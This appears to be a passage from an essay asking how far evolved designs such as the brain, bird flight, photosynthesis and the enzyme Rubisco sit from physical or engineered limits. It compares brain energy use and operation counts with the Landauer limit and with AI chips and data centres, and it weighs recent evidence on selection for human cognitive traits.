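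The hypothesis is appealing but has little support. Humans differ from monkeys in many ways besides Olduvai, and the same part of chromosome 1 holds dozens of other genes, any of which could be responsible. Sikela and Searles Quick acknowledge that the studies linking copy number to test scores had modest samples, and that little is known about what the protein does in a cell.

Broader genetic data only partly fit a trade-off. Savage and colleagues found that variants linked to higher test scores also tend to go with a higher risk of autism, as a trade-off would predict, but with a lower risk of schizophrenia and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and with longer life. For schizophrenia and ADHD, much of the genetic variation looks more like a burden of slightly harmful mutations that selection has yet to remove. The link with longer life is also the opposite of the result in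 guppies and flies, though it may be partly because people with high scores today tend to be richer.

Griffin, Gosrani and Eccles (2026), in *Beyond Comorbidity*, argue against the idea that selection favored a single best kind of mind. In their view, the common, highly heritable forms of autism and ADHD persist because such minds did well in some settings and badly in others. This could be true of some variants, but persistence doesn't prove it, because thousands of variants, each with a tiny effect, can stay common without helping anyone.

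### Selection on humans in recent times

Present-day data show that selection is still acting. Kong and colleagues (2017) compared a polygenic score for schooling with the family records of 109,120 Icelanders. People with higher scores had fewer children, and had them later, even among people with the same amount of education. Among Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, the average score fell by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade. Because the score captures only part of the inherited component, Kong and colleagues estimated that the whole component might be falling two or three times as fast.

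At a constant 0.010 standard deviations per decade, the score would fall by one standard deviation in a thousand years, which is quick for evolution. The decline made almost no difference to the people alive at the time, and in many countries IQ scores rose by several points per decade over much of the same period because of changes in schooling, health and daily life. The decline depends on modern conditions such as contraception and long education, and may not last.

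Ancient DNA suggests the opposite trend over a longer period. In a 2024 preprint, Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues compared the DNA of people living in Europe and western Asia today with that of more than 8,000 people who lived there during the last 14,000 years. They looked for changes in variant frequency too steady to result from migration or drift. Variants now associated with more schooling, higher income and better test scores had become more common, while those linked to schizophrenia and bipolar disorder had become rarer.

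If both trends are real, selection on these variants has changed direction within a few thousand years, which fits a moving optimum better than a fixed peak. But we have no intelligence test scores from the Bronze Age, and hardly anyone then went to school. A variant associated with longer schooling today may have spread among early farmers because it delayed childbearing, improved health or affected some other trait that no one has measured.

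Several studies had reported that selection made northern Europeans taller than southern Europeans. In 2019 two teams, led by Jeremy Berg and Mashaal Sohail, repeated the analysis with data less affected by differences in ancestry, and most of the evidence for selection disappeared. The earlier studies had slightly misestimated the effects of thousands of genetic variants, and these errors added up because they were biased in the same direction. Genetic scores for schooling are more prone to this error than scores for height, because schooling depends more on where and how people live.

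These findings do not support ranking populations by intelligence. Researchers built the scores mainly from data on people of European descent, and they predict poorly for others. When Lee and colleagues (2018) applied a schooling score to African Americans, it lost about 85 per cent of its predictive power. Markers lie at different distances from the variants responsible in different populations, common variants in one population may be rare in another, and the same variant can have different effects in different environments. A difference between two populations' average scores can come from any of these, from chance changes in how common the variants are, or from environmental effects that researchers mistook for genetic ones in the original study. Nobody can remove all of these influences, so we cannot infer from such a difference which population, if either, has the higher inherited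 ability.

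## How far the brain is from the limits of physics

Breeding and genetics show what brains built from cells might still become. Machines don't have to use cells, so the limits that matter for them are the ones physics places on every computer. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* (Korteling et al., 2021) suggests judging human intelligence on a scale from zero to what is physically possible, and argues that no physical law prevents a machine from becoming far more intelligent than we are. Nobody can mark our place on that scale because physics has no unit of intelligence, but we can compare brains and machines as computing devices by their use of energy, time and information.

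### The brain's energy budget

A neuron signals by sending a brief electrical pulse, or *spike*, along its output fibre to junctions with other neurons, called synapses. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* (Ma and Guo, 2026) uses figures of 86 billion neurons and about 5,000 synapses per neuron, which gives a human brain roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ synapses. The brain runs on about 20 watts. Sharna Jamadar's laboratory found that it uses only about 5 per cent more energy when working on a task than at rest, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think?* (2025).

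The cortex uses far more energy to send signals than to compute. *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (Levy and Calvert, 2021) estimates that the whole cortex uses 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication. It counts as computation only the work a neuron does in combining its inputs. Much of the rest of the brain's 20 watts turns to heat when cells convert glucose into ATP, the molecule that carries energy inside them, or goes to other brain regions and to upkeep. These figures depend on where one draws the line between computing and communicating. The pair's earlier paper, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (2020), gave a ratio of about 20 to 1.

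Energy limits how often neurons in the human cortex can fire. Each spike uses about two billion ATP molecules, and the cortex has about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ a second available for spikes. That is enough for each of its 16 billion neurons to fire about once every five seconds, though other estimates of the average rate run to a few spikes a second. A single neuron can fire hundreds of times a second for short periods, but the cortex doesn't have enough energy for all of them to do so. Signals travel at about 100 metres a second in the fastest nerve fibres and at less than one metre a second in thin fibres without insulation.

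### Why neurons are slow and quiet

Laughlin (2012), in *Energy efficiency and the design of brains*, argues that energy limits how many signals a brain can send, and that this put strong pressure on evolution to use signals efficiently. One result is *sparse coding*, in which few neurons are active at any one time.

A neuron can convey more information per unit of energy by staying silent most of the time. Suppose, as an invented example, that a neuron either fires or stays silent in each time slot of a hundredth of a second. It uses one unit of energy per slot to stay alive and 100 more whenever it fires. It conveys the most information if it fires half the time: one bit per slot (a bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers), for an average of 51 units of energy. If it fires in only 3 slots out of 100, it conveys 0.19 bits per slot for an average of 4 units,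 which is about two and a half times as much information per unit of energy.

Experiments on real synapses have found the same tradeoff between information and energy. *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* reports that, at the synapse that relays signals from the eye to the thalamus, a hub deep in the brain, larger electrical currents would have transmitted more information, but the natural current transmitted the most information per unit of energy. Similar reasoning may explain why synapses in the cortex often fail to pass on a spike.

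These results are good evidence that at least parts of the brain are at a constrained optimum. Evolution seems to have increased information per joule by giving up some total information. An engineer with cheap electricity would not have to make the same trade-off.

### Ten bits a second

People also produce results slowly. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, collected measurements of human performance and found that most came to around 10 bits a second. For example, an expert typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

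People take in information slowly even before they move their fingers, so finger speed is not the main limit. A record-holder at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds before starting. A cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, or 12 a second. The other measurements range from 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. The light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, and even a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10.

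*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the measure is how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person removes each second. In typing, hitting a key harder doesn't count because it doesn't change the text. The measure also doesn't cover activities without a correct answer, such as dancing.

The figure of 10 bits a second also leaves out the work needed to reach an answer. A computer that runs for a month and prints a 100-digit prime factor of some huge number outputs 332 bits, or about one ten-thousandth of a bit per second, yet it may have done an enormous amount of computing. So we can't tell from the brain's output rate how much it computes, or how well. The rate does limit how quickly one person can deliver results. Zheng and Meister regard the gap between input and output as unexplained. If it comes from the way brains are organised, such as handling one demanding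 task at a time, people building machines may be able to avoid it.

### The least energy a bit can cost

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy. Imagine a box containing a single gas molecule, with a partition down the middle. The molecule stands for 0 if it is in the left half and 1 if it is in the right. To erase this bit, we have to reset it to 0 without checking which it was. We can remove the partition and slowly push a piston in from the right until the molecule has only the left half to move in. Halving the volume at a constant temperature *T* takes work equal to *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, and this work leaves the box as heat. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, that comes to

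1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

This is the *Landauer limit*. It applies to neurons and silicon alike, since it depends only on temperature.

To compare the brain with the limit, we need to estimate how many operations it performs. If we assume 10¹⁵ a second, then at 20 watts each operation uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, about 6.7 million times the limit. Measurements of tissue point to a similar amount. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) estimates that a synapse in primate cortex uses between 160,000 and 280,000 ATP molecules, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, each second. If a spike reaches each synapse about once a second, the synapse uses about that much energy per spike. *Brain activity and cognition* reports that Laughlin and his colleagues found that blowflies use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules to process one bit of visual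 information.

But an operation involves more than erasing one bit. An ordinary digital circuit needs about 300 logic gates to multiply two 8-bit numbers, and most of these gates discard information each time they work. The Landauer limit also leaves out the energy needed for speed and for protection against errors. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* uses 40 *kT* per bit, 58 times the limit, as an ambitious but realistic figure for future electronics. At that rate, 300 gates would use 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per multiplication. The brain's 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation would then be about 400 times the practical minimum, rather than 6.7 million times the Landauer limit for one bit.

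The gap could also be larger than it looks, because computing does not require erasing information. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer could in principle run every step reversibly and so avoid Landauer's minimum. Engineers have not yet built a reversible computer that competes with ordinary ones, and such a machine would probably have to run slowly.

### How many operations does a brain perform?

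The assumed 10¹⁵ comes from Carlsmith, who investigated for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy how much computing power would be enough to match the brain. He measured it in *FLOP/s*, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and considered four ways of estimating it:

- work out what it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to perform its tasks
- find a part of the brain whose job machines can already do, and scale up
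- use the brain's energy budget and the Landauer limit to set a maximum
- use the amount of communication in the brain.

The brain's 20 watts could power at most 6.7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second, so if every operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more operations than that. Carlsmith's estimates based on the brain's mechanisms were much lower, mostly between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, he thought 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not enough to match the brain.

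| Assumed operations per second | Energy per operation at 20 W | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 2 × 10⁻¹² J | 670 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ J | 6.7 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ J | 67,000 |

Carlsmith's figure is also an estimate of how much computing a machine would need to match a person, which may differ from how much the brain does. If someone found software that matched a person with 10¹³ FLOP/s, the brain would look a hundred times less efficient in this table, even though the brain itself had not changed.

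Stiefel and Coggan warn in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* that FLOP/s, which counts arithmetic operations, may be the wrong measure for a nervous system. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* instead rates the brain by its internal communication, because that uses much of the brain's energy.

Published comparisons with the limit therefore differ enormously. Levy and Calvert calculate that a neuron's computing is 10⁸ times less efficient than the physical ideal, while Ma and Guo conclude that the brain uses only 1.26 times the Landauer limit. Ma and Guo simulated networks of up to 15,600 idealised neurons, in which repeating patterns of spikes store information, and scaled the result up to a whole brain performing 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. A brain running at that rate on 20 watts would use about a thousand times the limit per operation, so their figure of 1.26 must come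 from counting many bits for each operation or from using a smaller power budget. I would give it little weight until someone tests the storage mechanism in real brains.

### Is the brain near a practical limit?

In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), Jacob Cannell argued that the bare Landauer limit is a useless comparison because no working computer could approach it. Once we count the energy that wires and reliable signals need, he thinks, the brain's efficiency is within about a factor of ten of the best possible for a device of its size. That would leave little room for machines to become far more efficient than brains. He inferred that human-level AI would arrive only near the end of the long improvement in conventional chips, and that rapid progress beyond human level would be harder.

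He argues that a bit needs between 0.1 and 1 electronvolt to survive random jostling, roughly 5 to 50 times the Landauer limit. He then treats a wire as a row of pieces about a nanometre long, each of which needs that much energy to pass a bit along. This gives about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometre. If the brain has a billion metres of wiring that carries 10 bits a second, reliable signalling needs at least about 1 watt.

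Cannell's argument about synapses depends on their precision. A synapse passes on a signal of varying strength by letting charged atoms through, and the number that get through varies by chance. If *N* atoms get through on average, the random variation is about √*N*, so the synapse can distinguish roughly √*N* levels of strength. To distinguish the 256 levels of an 8-bit number, it needs about 65,000 atoms. Cannell rounds this to 100,000 and estimates 0.1 to 1 watt for all the brain's synapses together.

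Cannell also defends the brain's slowness. If a device like the brain uses 10 watts at a thousand steps per second, it would need about 10 megawatts at a billion steps per second, and packed into a skull it would become hotter than the surface of the sun. He argues that a huge, slow memory is more useful than a small, fast one that uses the same amount of power.

Critics pointed out that the energy holding a bit securely in place does not all have to turn into heat when the bit changes, so a reliable computer could in principle waste much less than Cannell assumes. One gave the example of an ordinary network cable, which carries 10 billion bits a second over 100 metres with 2 to 5 watts at each end. That is 2 to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per bit per millimetre, below Cannell's range of 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻¹³. Cannell replied that his wire model predicts the capacitance of real wires, and his range does fit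 the wiring inside chips. A cable is also far too thick to connect neurons or transistors. But the example suggests that his figure describes one way of building wires rather than a law of physics.

The synapse calculation is just as sensitive to its assumptions. Cannell cites measurements in which the average precision of a synapse is closer to 5 bits than 8. By the same square-root rule, 5 bits requires about 1,000 carriers, which lowers the minimum energy by a factor of 64. He replies that the most precise synapses account for most of the total. He may be right, but nobody knows how much precision thinking requires.

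I find another objection more damaging. Cannell mostly asks how efficiently a device could perform the brain's own operations, but a different method might need far fewer of them. For example, a neuron that can fire at most a thousand times a second can take part in no more than a hundred successive steps in a tenth of a second. A fast chip could run a method that needs 100,000 steps in that time, each using the result of the one before, but a brain couldn't. Cannell answers that brain circuits compare well with the best known designs for the tasks that researchers understand, and that fetching data from distant memory cancels much of the benefit of a fast processor. This is a reasonable answer for vision, where both brains and chips do well by working in parallel. It doesn't settle the matter for planning or mathematics, because we know much less about what those tasks require.

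### What an AI chip uses

Nvidia rates its B200, a widely used AI chip, at about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, while drawing about 1,000 watts. That is 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, or 150 million times the Landauer limit. On 4-bit numbers, the chip uses about a quarter as much energy per operation. General scientific machines use more, because they work with more precise numbers. Stiefel and Coggan's figures for the supercomputer Frontier, 21 megawatts for 1.685 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, come to about 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules per operation.

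If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, it is about 20 times more efficient than the B200. At 10¹⁷ it is about 2,000 times more efficient, but at 10¹³ the chip is more efficient. The common claim that brains are vastly more efficient than computers therefore depends on an uncertain estimate. The claim also often relies on brain simulations, which are a poor guide to the computing power needed to match the brain. *Information Thermodynamics*, for example, compares the brain's 10 to 20 watts with about 400,000 watts for the supercomputer that the Blue Brain Project used to simulate brain tissue. But copying the chemistry of neurons takes far more work than doing what the neurons do, just as simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator takes more work than adding two numbers.

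Chips, like brains, use most of their energy to move information. *On the spatiotemporal behavior in biology-mimicking computing systems* (2020) reports that only about 20 per cent of a computer's power goes into computing. According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, fetching two 32-bit numbers from memory can take 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. The addition takes about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, the same as one brain operation if the brain performs 10¹⁵ a second. AI chips compensate by using each fetched number many times. A brain avoids most of this fetching because its synapses both store information and compute with it.

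### Legg's four comparisons

Machines have less need to match the brain's efficiency if they can use more power. In *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), an episode of Google DeepMind's podcast, the presenter Hannah Fry asked Legg whether AI would go beyond human understanding in science. He expected it to, "based on computation", and compared a brain with a data centre.

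| | Brain | Data centre | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 20 W | 200 MW | 10 million |
| Weight | a few pounds | several million pounds | about a million |
| Signals per second on a channel | 100 to 200 | 10 billion | 50 to 100 million |
| Signal speed | 30 m/s | 300,000 km/s | 10 million |

Legg concluded that machines have an advantage of six to eight orders of magnitude in all four respects at once, and that human intelligence is "absolutely not" the upper limit. He expects machines to surpass people at thinking, just as cranes lift more than people can and the Hubble telescope sees further.

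His figures are broadly right for the parts, but they overstate what a whole data centre gains from them.

I compare data centres with brains by counting chips rather than by weight, because much of a data centre consists of racks, pipes and cooling equipment. Suppose each B200 chip needs 2 kilowatts, including the equipment around it, and software achieves 40 per cent of the chip's rated speed. A 200-megawatt site then has 100,000 chips and performs about 9 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. That equals 90,000 brains if a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, but only 900 if it performs 10¹⁷. The site's advantage in memory is smaller. At about 190 gigabytes per chip, its fast memory holds 1.9 × 10¹⁶ bytes, about 70 times the 2.7 × 10¹⁴ bytes that a brain's synapses would hold if each stored 5 bits, as Cannell assumes.

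**Signalling rate.** AI chips run at about 2 gigahertz, not 10, although the links between them can carry more than 10 billion signals a second. A cortical neuron can fire faster than 100 hertz, but its average rate is far lower. It is still fair to say that single components of a machine signal millions of times faster than neurons, but a large network does not think faster by the same factor. A B200 chip can read about 8 trillion bytes a second from its memory, so reading all 190 gigabytes takes about 24 milliseconds. A network that filled the site's memory could therefore use all its connections only about 40 times a second, which is slower than Legg's figure for the brain. Builders can speed this up by spreading a network over more chips or using only part of it at each step. They can also use each number for many conversations while it is on the processor, which is why Cannell expects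 such hardware to run many copies of a mind at ordinary speed more easily than one copy at great speed.

Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so they can cross a 300-metre data centre in 1.5 microseconds. A nerve signal travelling at 30 metres a second takes about 3 milliseconds to cross a 10-centimetre brain. Light is 10 million times faster than that nerve signal, but because the data centre is much bigger than the brain, signals cross it only about 2,000 times faster, and switches along the route reduce this advantage further. Relative to the speed of its parts, the data centre communicates more slowly than the brain. A 2-gigahertz processor goes through 3,000 cycles while a signal crosses the site, whereas a signal crosses the brain in less than the 10 milliseconds between spikes of a neuron firing 100 times a second. Data centres are therefore better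 suited to problems that divide into separate pieces than to those that need constant exchanges between distant parts.

The advantage ranges from a factor of about 70 for memory to about 90,000 for arithmetic at 10¹⁵ operations, but multiplying the four ratios together would be a mistake. Legg's comparisons also leave out digital machines' ability to copy what they have learned to one another, which Geoffrey Hinton has stressed.

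It is less clear how much the extra capacity would help. If a planning problem can be solved only by trying every combination of yes-or-no choices, each added choice doubles the work. A machine with a million times a person's capacity could then handle only about 20 more choices, because 2²⁰ is about a million. For other problems the work grows much more slowly, and the same advantage could be decisive. Legg raised the possibility that the computational complexity of some tasks will keep machines from doing much better than people at them. He also expects AI to go far beyond us as we learn more about how to build intelligent systems. Hardware can't replace that understanding, since a data centre running accounting software has all four of Legg's advantages without having human-level intelligence.

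### Efficiency and total capacity

Cannell and Legg disagree less than they appear to, because Cannell is mainly concerned with how much computing a machine can do per joule and Legg with how much it can do in total. Even if Cannell is right that no machine will ever use less energy per operation than a brain, a 200-megawatt site with the brain's efficiency would perform as many operations as ten million brains. A forager could not have found enough food to power even two brains. The brain may therefore be close to the most efficient design that cells allow and still do far less computing than physics allows in one system.

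Poor efficiency makes a machine more expensive to run, and how much this matters depends on where the true figure falls in Carlsmith's range. With the same assumptions about chips, 10¹⁵ operations a second takes about 2.2 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is about $2,000 of electricity a year, far less than a skilled worker's salary in a rich country. At 10¹⁷ operations a second, it is about $200,000 a year, and a machine that merely matched one person would be hard to justify.

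## Where engineering has beaten evolved designs and where it has not

Evolution and engineers have both produced things that fly, capture sunlight, pump blood and detect light. If engineers usually surpass the evolved version eventually, we have some reason to expect the same with intelligence. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019) described a project to look for patterns across such problems. Flight and solar energy are two of the better-measured cases. Photosynthesis depends on an enzyme that biologists have spent decades trying to improve.

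### Flight

Aircraft fly much faster than animals and carry much heavier loads. According to ScienceBlog's *Birds, bats and insects hold secrets for aerospace engineers*, a Blackbird jet flies at nearly 2,000 miles an hour and a common pigeon at 50. A fully laden Boeing 747 weighs over 360 tonnes, while the largest flying animals known, extinct pterosaurs, probably weighed about a quarter of a tonne. But birds are more agile. A barn swallow can roll at more than 5,000 degrees a second, about seven times as fast as an aerobatic Skyhawk plane.

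Energy use is much closer. AI Impacts (2020) estimated how far various animals and machines can move their own weight on a given amount of energy. Its figures imply the following amounts of energy to move one kilogram one kilometre:

| Flyer | Energy (kJ per kg-km) |
|---|---|
| Wandering albatross | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 1.2 to 2.6 |
| Airbus A320 | 1.6 to 3.0 |
| Gossamer Albatross (human-powered aircraft) | 2.2 to 5.3 |
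| Monarch butterfly | 2.8 to 15 |
| Wright Flyer | 16 to 45 |

These figures are based on the total weight of the animal or machine. Per kilogram of cargo, a 747 that is one-third cargo by weight needs three times as much energy.

The albatross gets much of its energy from the wind. The figure that appears to put it ahead of every aircraft in the table excludes this wind energy, because Fernandez (2020), in *Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight*, divided the bird's average speed by only the food energy it uses in flight. Albatrosses draw energy from the difference between slow air near the waves and faster air above, a technique that Richardson, Wakefield and Phillips (2018), in *Flight speed and performance of the wandering albatross with respect to wind*, call dynamic soaring.

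We can estimate how the albatross would do without this help. Life Itself's *Planes II*, a web copy of a chapter by the physicist David MacKay, explains that a flyer has to spend energy both on pushing air down to stay up and on overcoming drag. At the best speed the two are equal, and the thrust needed is the flyer's weight divided by its *lift-to-drag ratio*, which depends on its shape. The energy needed per kilogram per metre is then

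*g* ÷ (lift-to-drag ratio × engine efficiency),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. Size does not appear in the formula. With a ratio of 20 and engines that turn a third of the fuel's energy into thrust, the result is about 1.5 kilojoules per kilogram-kilometre. An albatross also has a ratio of about 20. If its muscles turn a quarter of its food energy into work, it would need about 2 kilojoules in still air, much the same as an airliner.

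AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) originally found the albatross two to eight times more efficient than the best machine. In 2022 AI Impacts added the Zephyr S, an unmanned solar-powered aircraft, scored it about fifty times better than the albatross's average, and concluded that engineers had beaten evolution. That conclusion rests on an error. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) divided a flight of 56,000 kilometres by the energy in one full battery, although the aircraft's solar panels recharge the battery every day. A US Army account quoted on the same page gives about 1,500 flight hours, or 62 days. If the Zephyr used one full battery each night and as much energy again each day, it would have needed about 1.1 kilojoules per kilogram-kilometre, over 120 times more than AI Impacts calculated. That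 would make it slightly more efficient than a 747 but less efficient than an albatross helped by the wind.

Birds and aircraft also have similar ranges, because body fat and jet fuel both hold about 40 megajoules per kilogram. In MacKay's model, a flyer of any size can go about 13,000 kilometres if fuel makes up nearly half its starting weight. A 747 flew 16,560 kilometres non-stop in 1989, and a young bar-tailed godwit flew about 13,560 from Alaska to Tasmania in 2022. Aircraft fly farther when their builders load them with more fuel than an animal could carry. The GlobalFlyer, which flew 41,467 kilometres with some help from the jet stream, was 83 per cent fuel by weight at take-off. A bird with the same proportion of fuel would take off carrying five times its lean weight in fat.

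The 747 flies about 20 times as fast as an albatross and carries hundreds of people. Its main advantage is how fast it can burn fuel. At cruising speed it uses about 120 megawatts, which per kilogram is about 75 times the albatross's rate. Muscle cannot release energy that quickly for hours. Aircraft therefore outperform birds mainly through power, and hardly at all through better aerodynamics. MacKay thinks the shape of airliners is already close to its physical limit, and that each of the main proposals would bring an improvement of less than 10 per cent.

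### Capturing sunlight

Solar panels convert sunlight far more efficiently than plants do, but the usual figures for the two measure different things. A panel's rating is its electrical output in bright sun divided by the power of the light that falls on it, and does not include storage. A crop's efficiency is the energy in a year's harvest divided by the year's sunlight on the field. That energy is already stored in chemical form, and the plant has already used some of what it captured to grow and stay alive.

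Blankenship, Tiede and Barber (2011), in *Comparing Photosynthetic and Photovoltaic Efficiencies and Recognizing the Potential for Improvement*, made the comparison fairer by having the panels store energy too. Their panels split water to make hydrogen, which takes almost exactly as much energy as photosynthesis stores in sugar for each electron moved. Commercial panels were then about 18 per cent efficient. Over a year of changing sun angles they would average 95 per cent of that, and the equipment that splits water was about 80 per cent efficient:

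0.18 × 0.95 × 0.80 ≈ 14 per cent.

Solar panels used to split water could store only 10 or 11 per cent of the energy in sunlight as hydrogen if their voltage is poorly matched to the voltage the reaction needs. Crops typically store no more than 1 per cent over a year, and microalgae grown in tanks store about 3 per cent. The best crops reach 4.3 per cent during rapid growth, so part of the gap between crops and panels arises because fields are bare or half-grown for much of the year.

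Good commercial panels now convert 22 to 24 per cent of sunlight, which raises the 14 per cent to about 17. A panel with one light-absorbing material cannot exceed about 32 per cent in ordinary sunlight, because it cannot absorb low-energy light and wastes the surplus from high-energy light. In 2025 the manufacturer LONGi reported exceeding that limit, at nearly 35 per cent, with a small laboratory cell that stacks a second material on the silicon so that each absorbs a different part of the spectrum.

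Plants also use two light-absorbing systems in series, but both absorb much the same visible light and compete for it, which cuts efficiency nearly in half. Blankenship and colleagues suggest replacing one of them with a version based on bacterial pigments that absorb infrared light. They also think photosynthesis may be inefficient partly because early photosynthetic organisms inherited "legacy biochemistry" that had evolved for other purposes. Photosynthesis is plausibly trapped at a local optimum, since each system now depends on the other and on everything that evolved around them.

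Other losses probably helped the plant's ancestors. A leaf in full sun may waste up to 80 per cent of the light energy it absorbs, because it absorbs more than its chemistry can use. Paler leaves would let more light reach the leaves below and raise the yield of the whole field, but in the wild they would also let more light reach rivals. Selection favoured plants that left more descendants, even if this reduced the energy stored per square metre.

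Plants are still far better than machines at reproducing themselves. Duckweed, a small floating plant, can double its mass in a few days in good conditions, using sunlight, air and dissolved minerals. A solar panel takes about a year to generate the energy used to make it, and a factory has to make the next one.

### Rubisco

Rubisco is the enzyme that attaches carbon dioxide to a sugar in plants, algae and many bacteria, and it captures nearly all the carbon that ends up in our food. It seems poorly designed, because in a typical plant each active site processes only about three molecules of carbon dioxide a second, while many enzymes process hundreds or thousands of molecules. It also attaches oxygen by mistake, and undoing this can use up a quarter of the energy the plant first stored. Plants make up for its slowness by producing enormous quantities of it.

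In 2006 Guillaume Tcherkez, Graham Farquhar and John Andrews argued that Rubisco may nevertheless be close to perfect. Carbon dioxide and oxygen are small molecules with few features for an enzyme to bind, so Rubisco can distinguish them only during the reaction, by tightly holding the sugar and the newly attached carbon dioxide in a shape that the oxygen reaction does not fit. But the tighter the hold, the longer the enzyme takes to split the resulting molecule and start the next reaction. More selective Rubiscos should therefore be slower, and the researchers found this pattern in the species they compared.

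Rubisco looks like a constrained optimum that shifts with the carbon dioxide supply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a selective version of the enzyme fixes 3 molecules of carbon dioxide a second and mistakenly reacts with 0.8 molecules of oxygen, and that each mistake loses half a molecule of carbon dioxide. Its net rate is 2.6. A faster version that fixes 4 but makes 3.2 mistakes has a net rate of 2.4, so the selective one is better in ordinary air. With enough carbon dioxide to prevent the mistakes, the faster version is better, because it fixes 4 molecules a second and the selective one fixes 3. Maize and other C4 plants, which concentrate carbon dioxide around their Rubisco, usually have a faster and less selective version.

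Later evidence has weakened the case without overturning it. The 2006 argument was based on about 20 species. When Avi Flamholz and colleagues collected data on about 300 in 2019, the link between speed and selectivity was much weaker, though nearly all the enzymes still handled between 1 and 10 molecules a second. Jacques Bouvier and colleagues argued in 2021 that shared ancestry has limited Rubisco's evolution more than any chemical trade-off has. Tcherkez and Farquhar disputed this. In 2024 Bouvier, David Emms and Steven Kelly reported that the enzyme is still getting faster and more selective in flowering plants, although its main gene is among the slowest-evolving known, with about one change to the protein every 7 million years. If they are right, plant Rubisco has not reached a peak, even after a very long period of strong selection.

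Biologists have also come close to directly testing whether Rubisco is at a local optimum. Noam Prywes, David Savage and colleagues (2025) made more than 99 per cent of the possible single amino-acid changes to one bacterium's Rubisco and measured how well each version supported growth in modified *E. coli*. A few changes increased the enzyme's affinity for carbon dioxide. They might not raise fitness in the original bacterium, because it lives in different conditions and also depends on the enzyme's other properties.

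Whether an engineered enzyme beats the evolved one can depend on the conditions it works in. Matthew Shoulders's group at MIT took an unusually fast Rubisco from bacteria that live with very little oxygen, and in 2025 reported mutations that made it up to 25 per cent more efficient in ordinary air. The same mutations made it about 16 per cent less efficient in conditions like the bacteria's own.

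The larger gains so far have come from leaving Rubisco alone and changing what surrounds it. In 2019 Paul South, Donald Ort and colleagues gave tobacco plants a shorter chemical route for processing the by-product made when Rubisco captures oxygen instead of carbon dioxide, and some of the plants produced over 40 per cent more biomass in field trials. Tobias Erb's group had gone further in 2016, building a cycle of 17 enzymes that fixes carbon dioxide without Rubisco. The cycle works in a test tube, where researchers have to supply the enzymes and energy, but it is far from working in a living plant.

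Whether Rubisco is at a local optimum or a constrained one depends on how large a change we consider. Chemistry may leave little room to improve the enzyme itself. A different cycle might be better for the whole plant, but plants may be unable to reach it because every intermediate form would starve. Biologists still disagree about this after decades of work on one protein, even though its function is simple to state and its performance can be measured. Nobody has an account of what limits the human brain that is nearly as specific as the one Tcherkez and his colleagues proposed for Rubisco, so confident statements about which type of optimum the brain occupies are premature.

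### More power and other materials

In both flight and solar energy, engineers used materials that no organism makes and left out most of what an organism has to do. An airliner does not have to find its own food, heal a cracked wing or raise young, and a solar panel does not have to fight off insects. Engineers could therefore optimize their designs for the few measures that buyers care about, while mines, refineries and factories supplied the materials, fuel and parts.

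Efficiency is less predictable. Solar panels are far more efficient than leaves at converting sunlight, airliners roughly match birds in still air, and the comparison between chips and brains depends on estimates of how many operations a brain performs. Artificial organs do much worse than natural ones. A mains-powered dialysis machine the size of a cabinet replaces only part of the work of two kidneys that weigh about 300 grams. Living things always outperform machines only in self-repair and self-construction.

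If the pattern holds for intelligence, we should expect machines to surpass people by using far more power and to depend on a large industry to build and maintain them. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo goes further. He argues that evolution produces intricate, efficient designs even where a crude one would do, so the brain's intricacy is almost no evidence that intelligent machines are hard to build. The Wright brothers built their aircraft when people still understood bird flight poorly. Kokotajlo and an assistant plotted the power-to-weight ratio of engines over time and found that powered flight arrived at about the time engines caught up with bird muscle. He thinks the size of a neural network and the length of its training may play the same part in AI as engine power did in flight.

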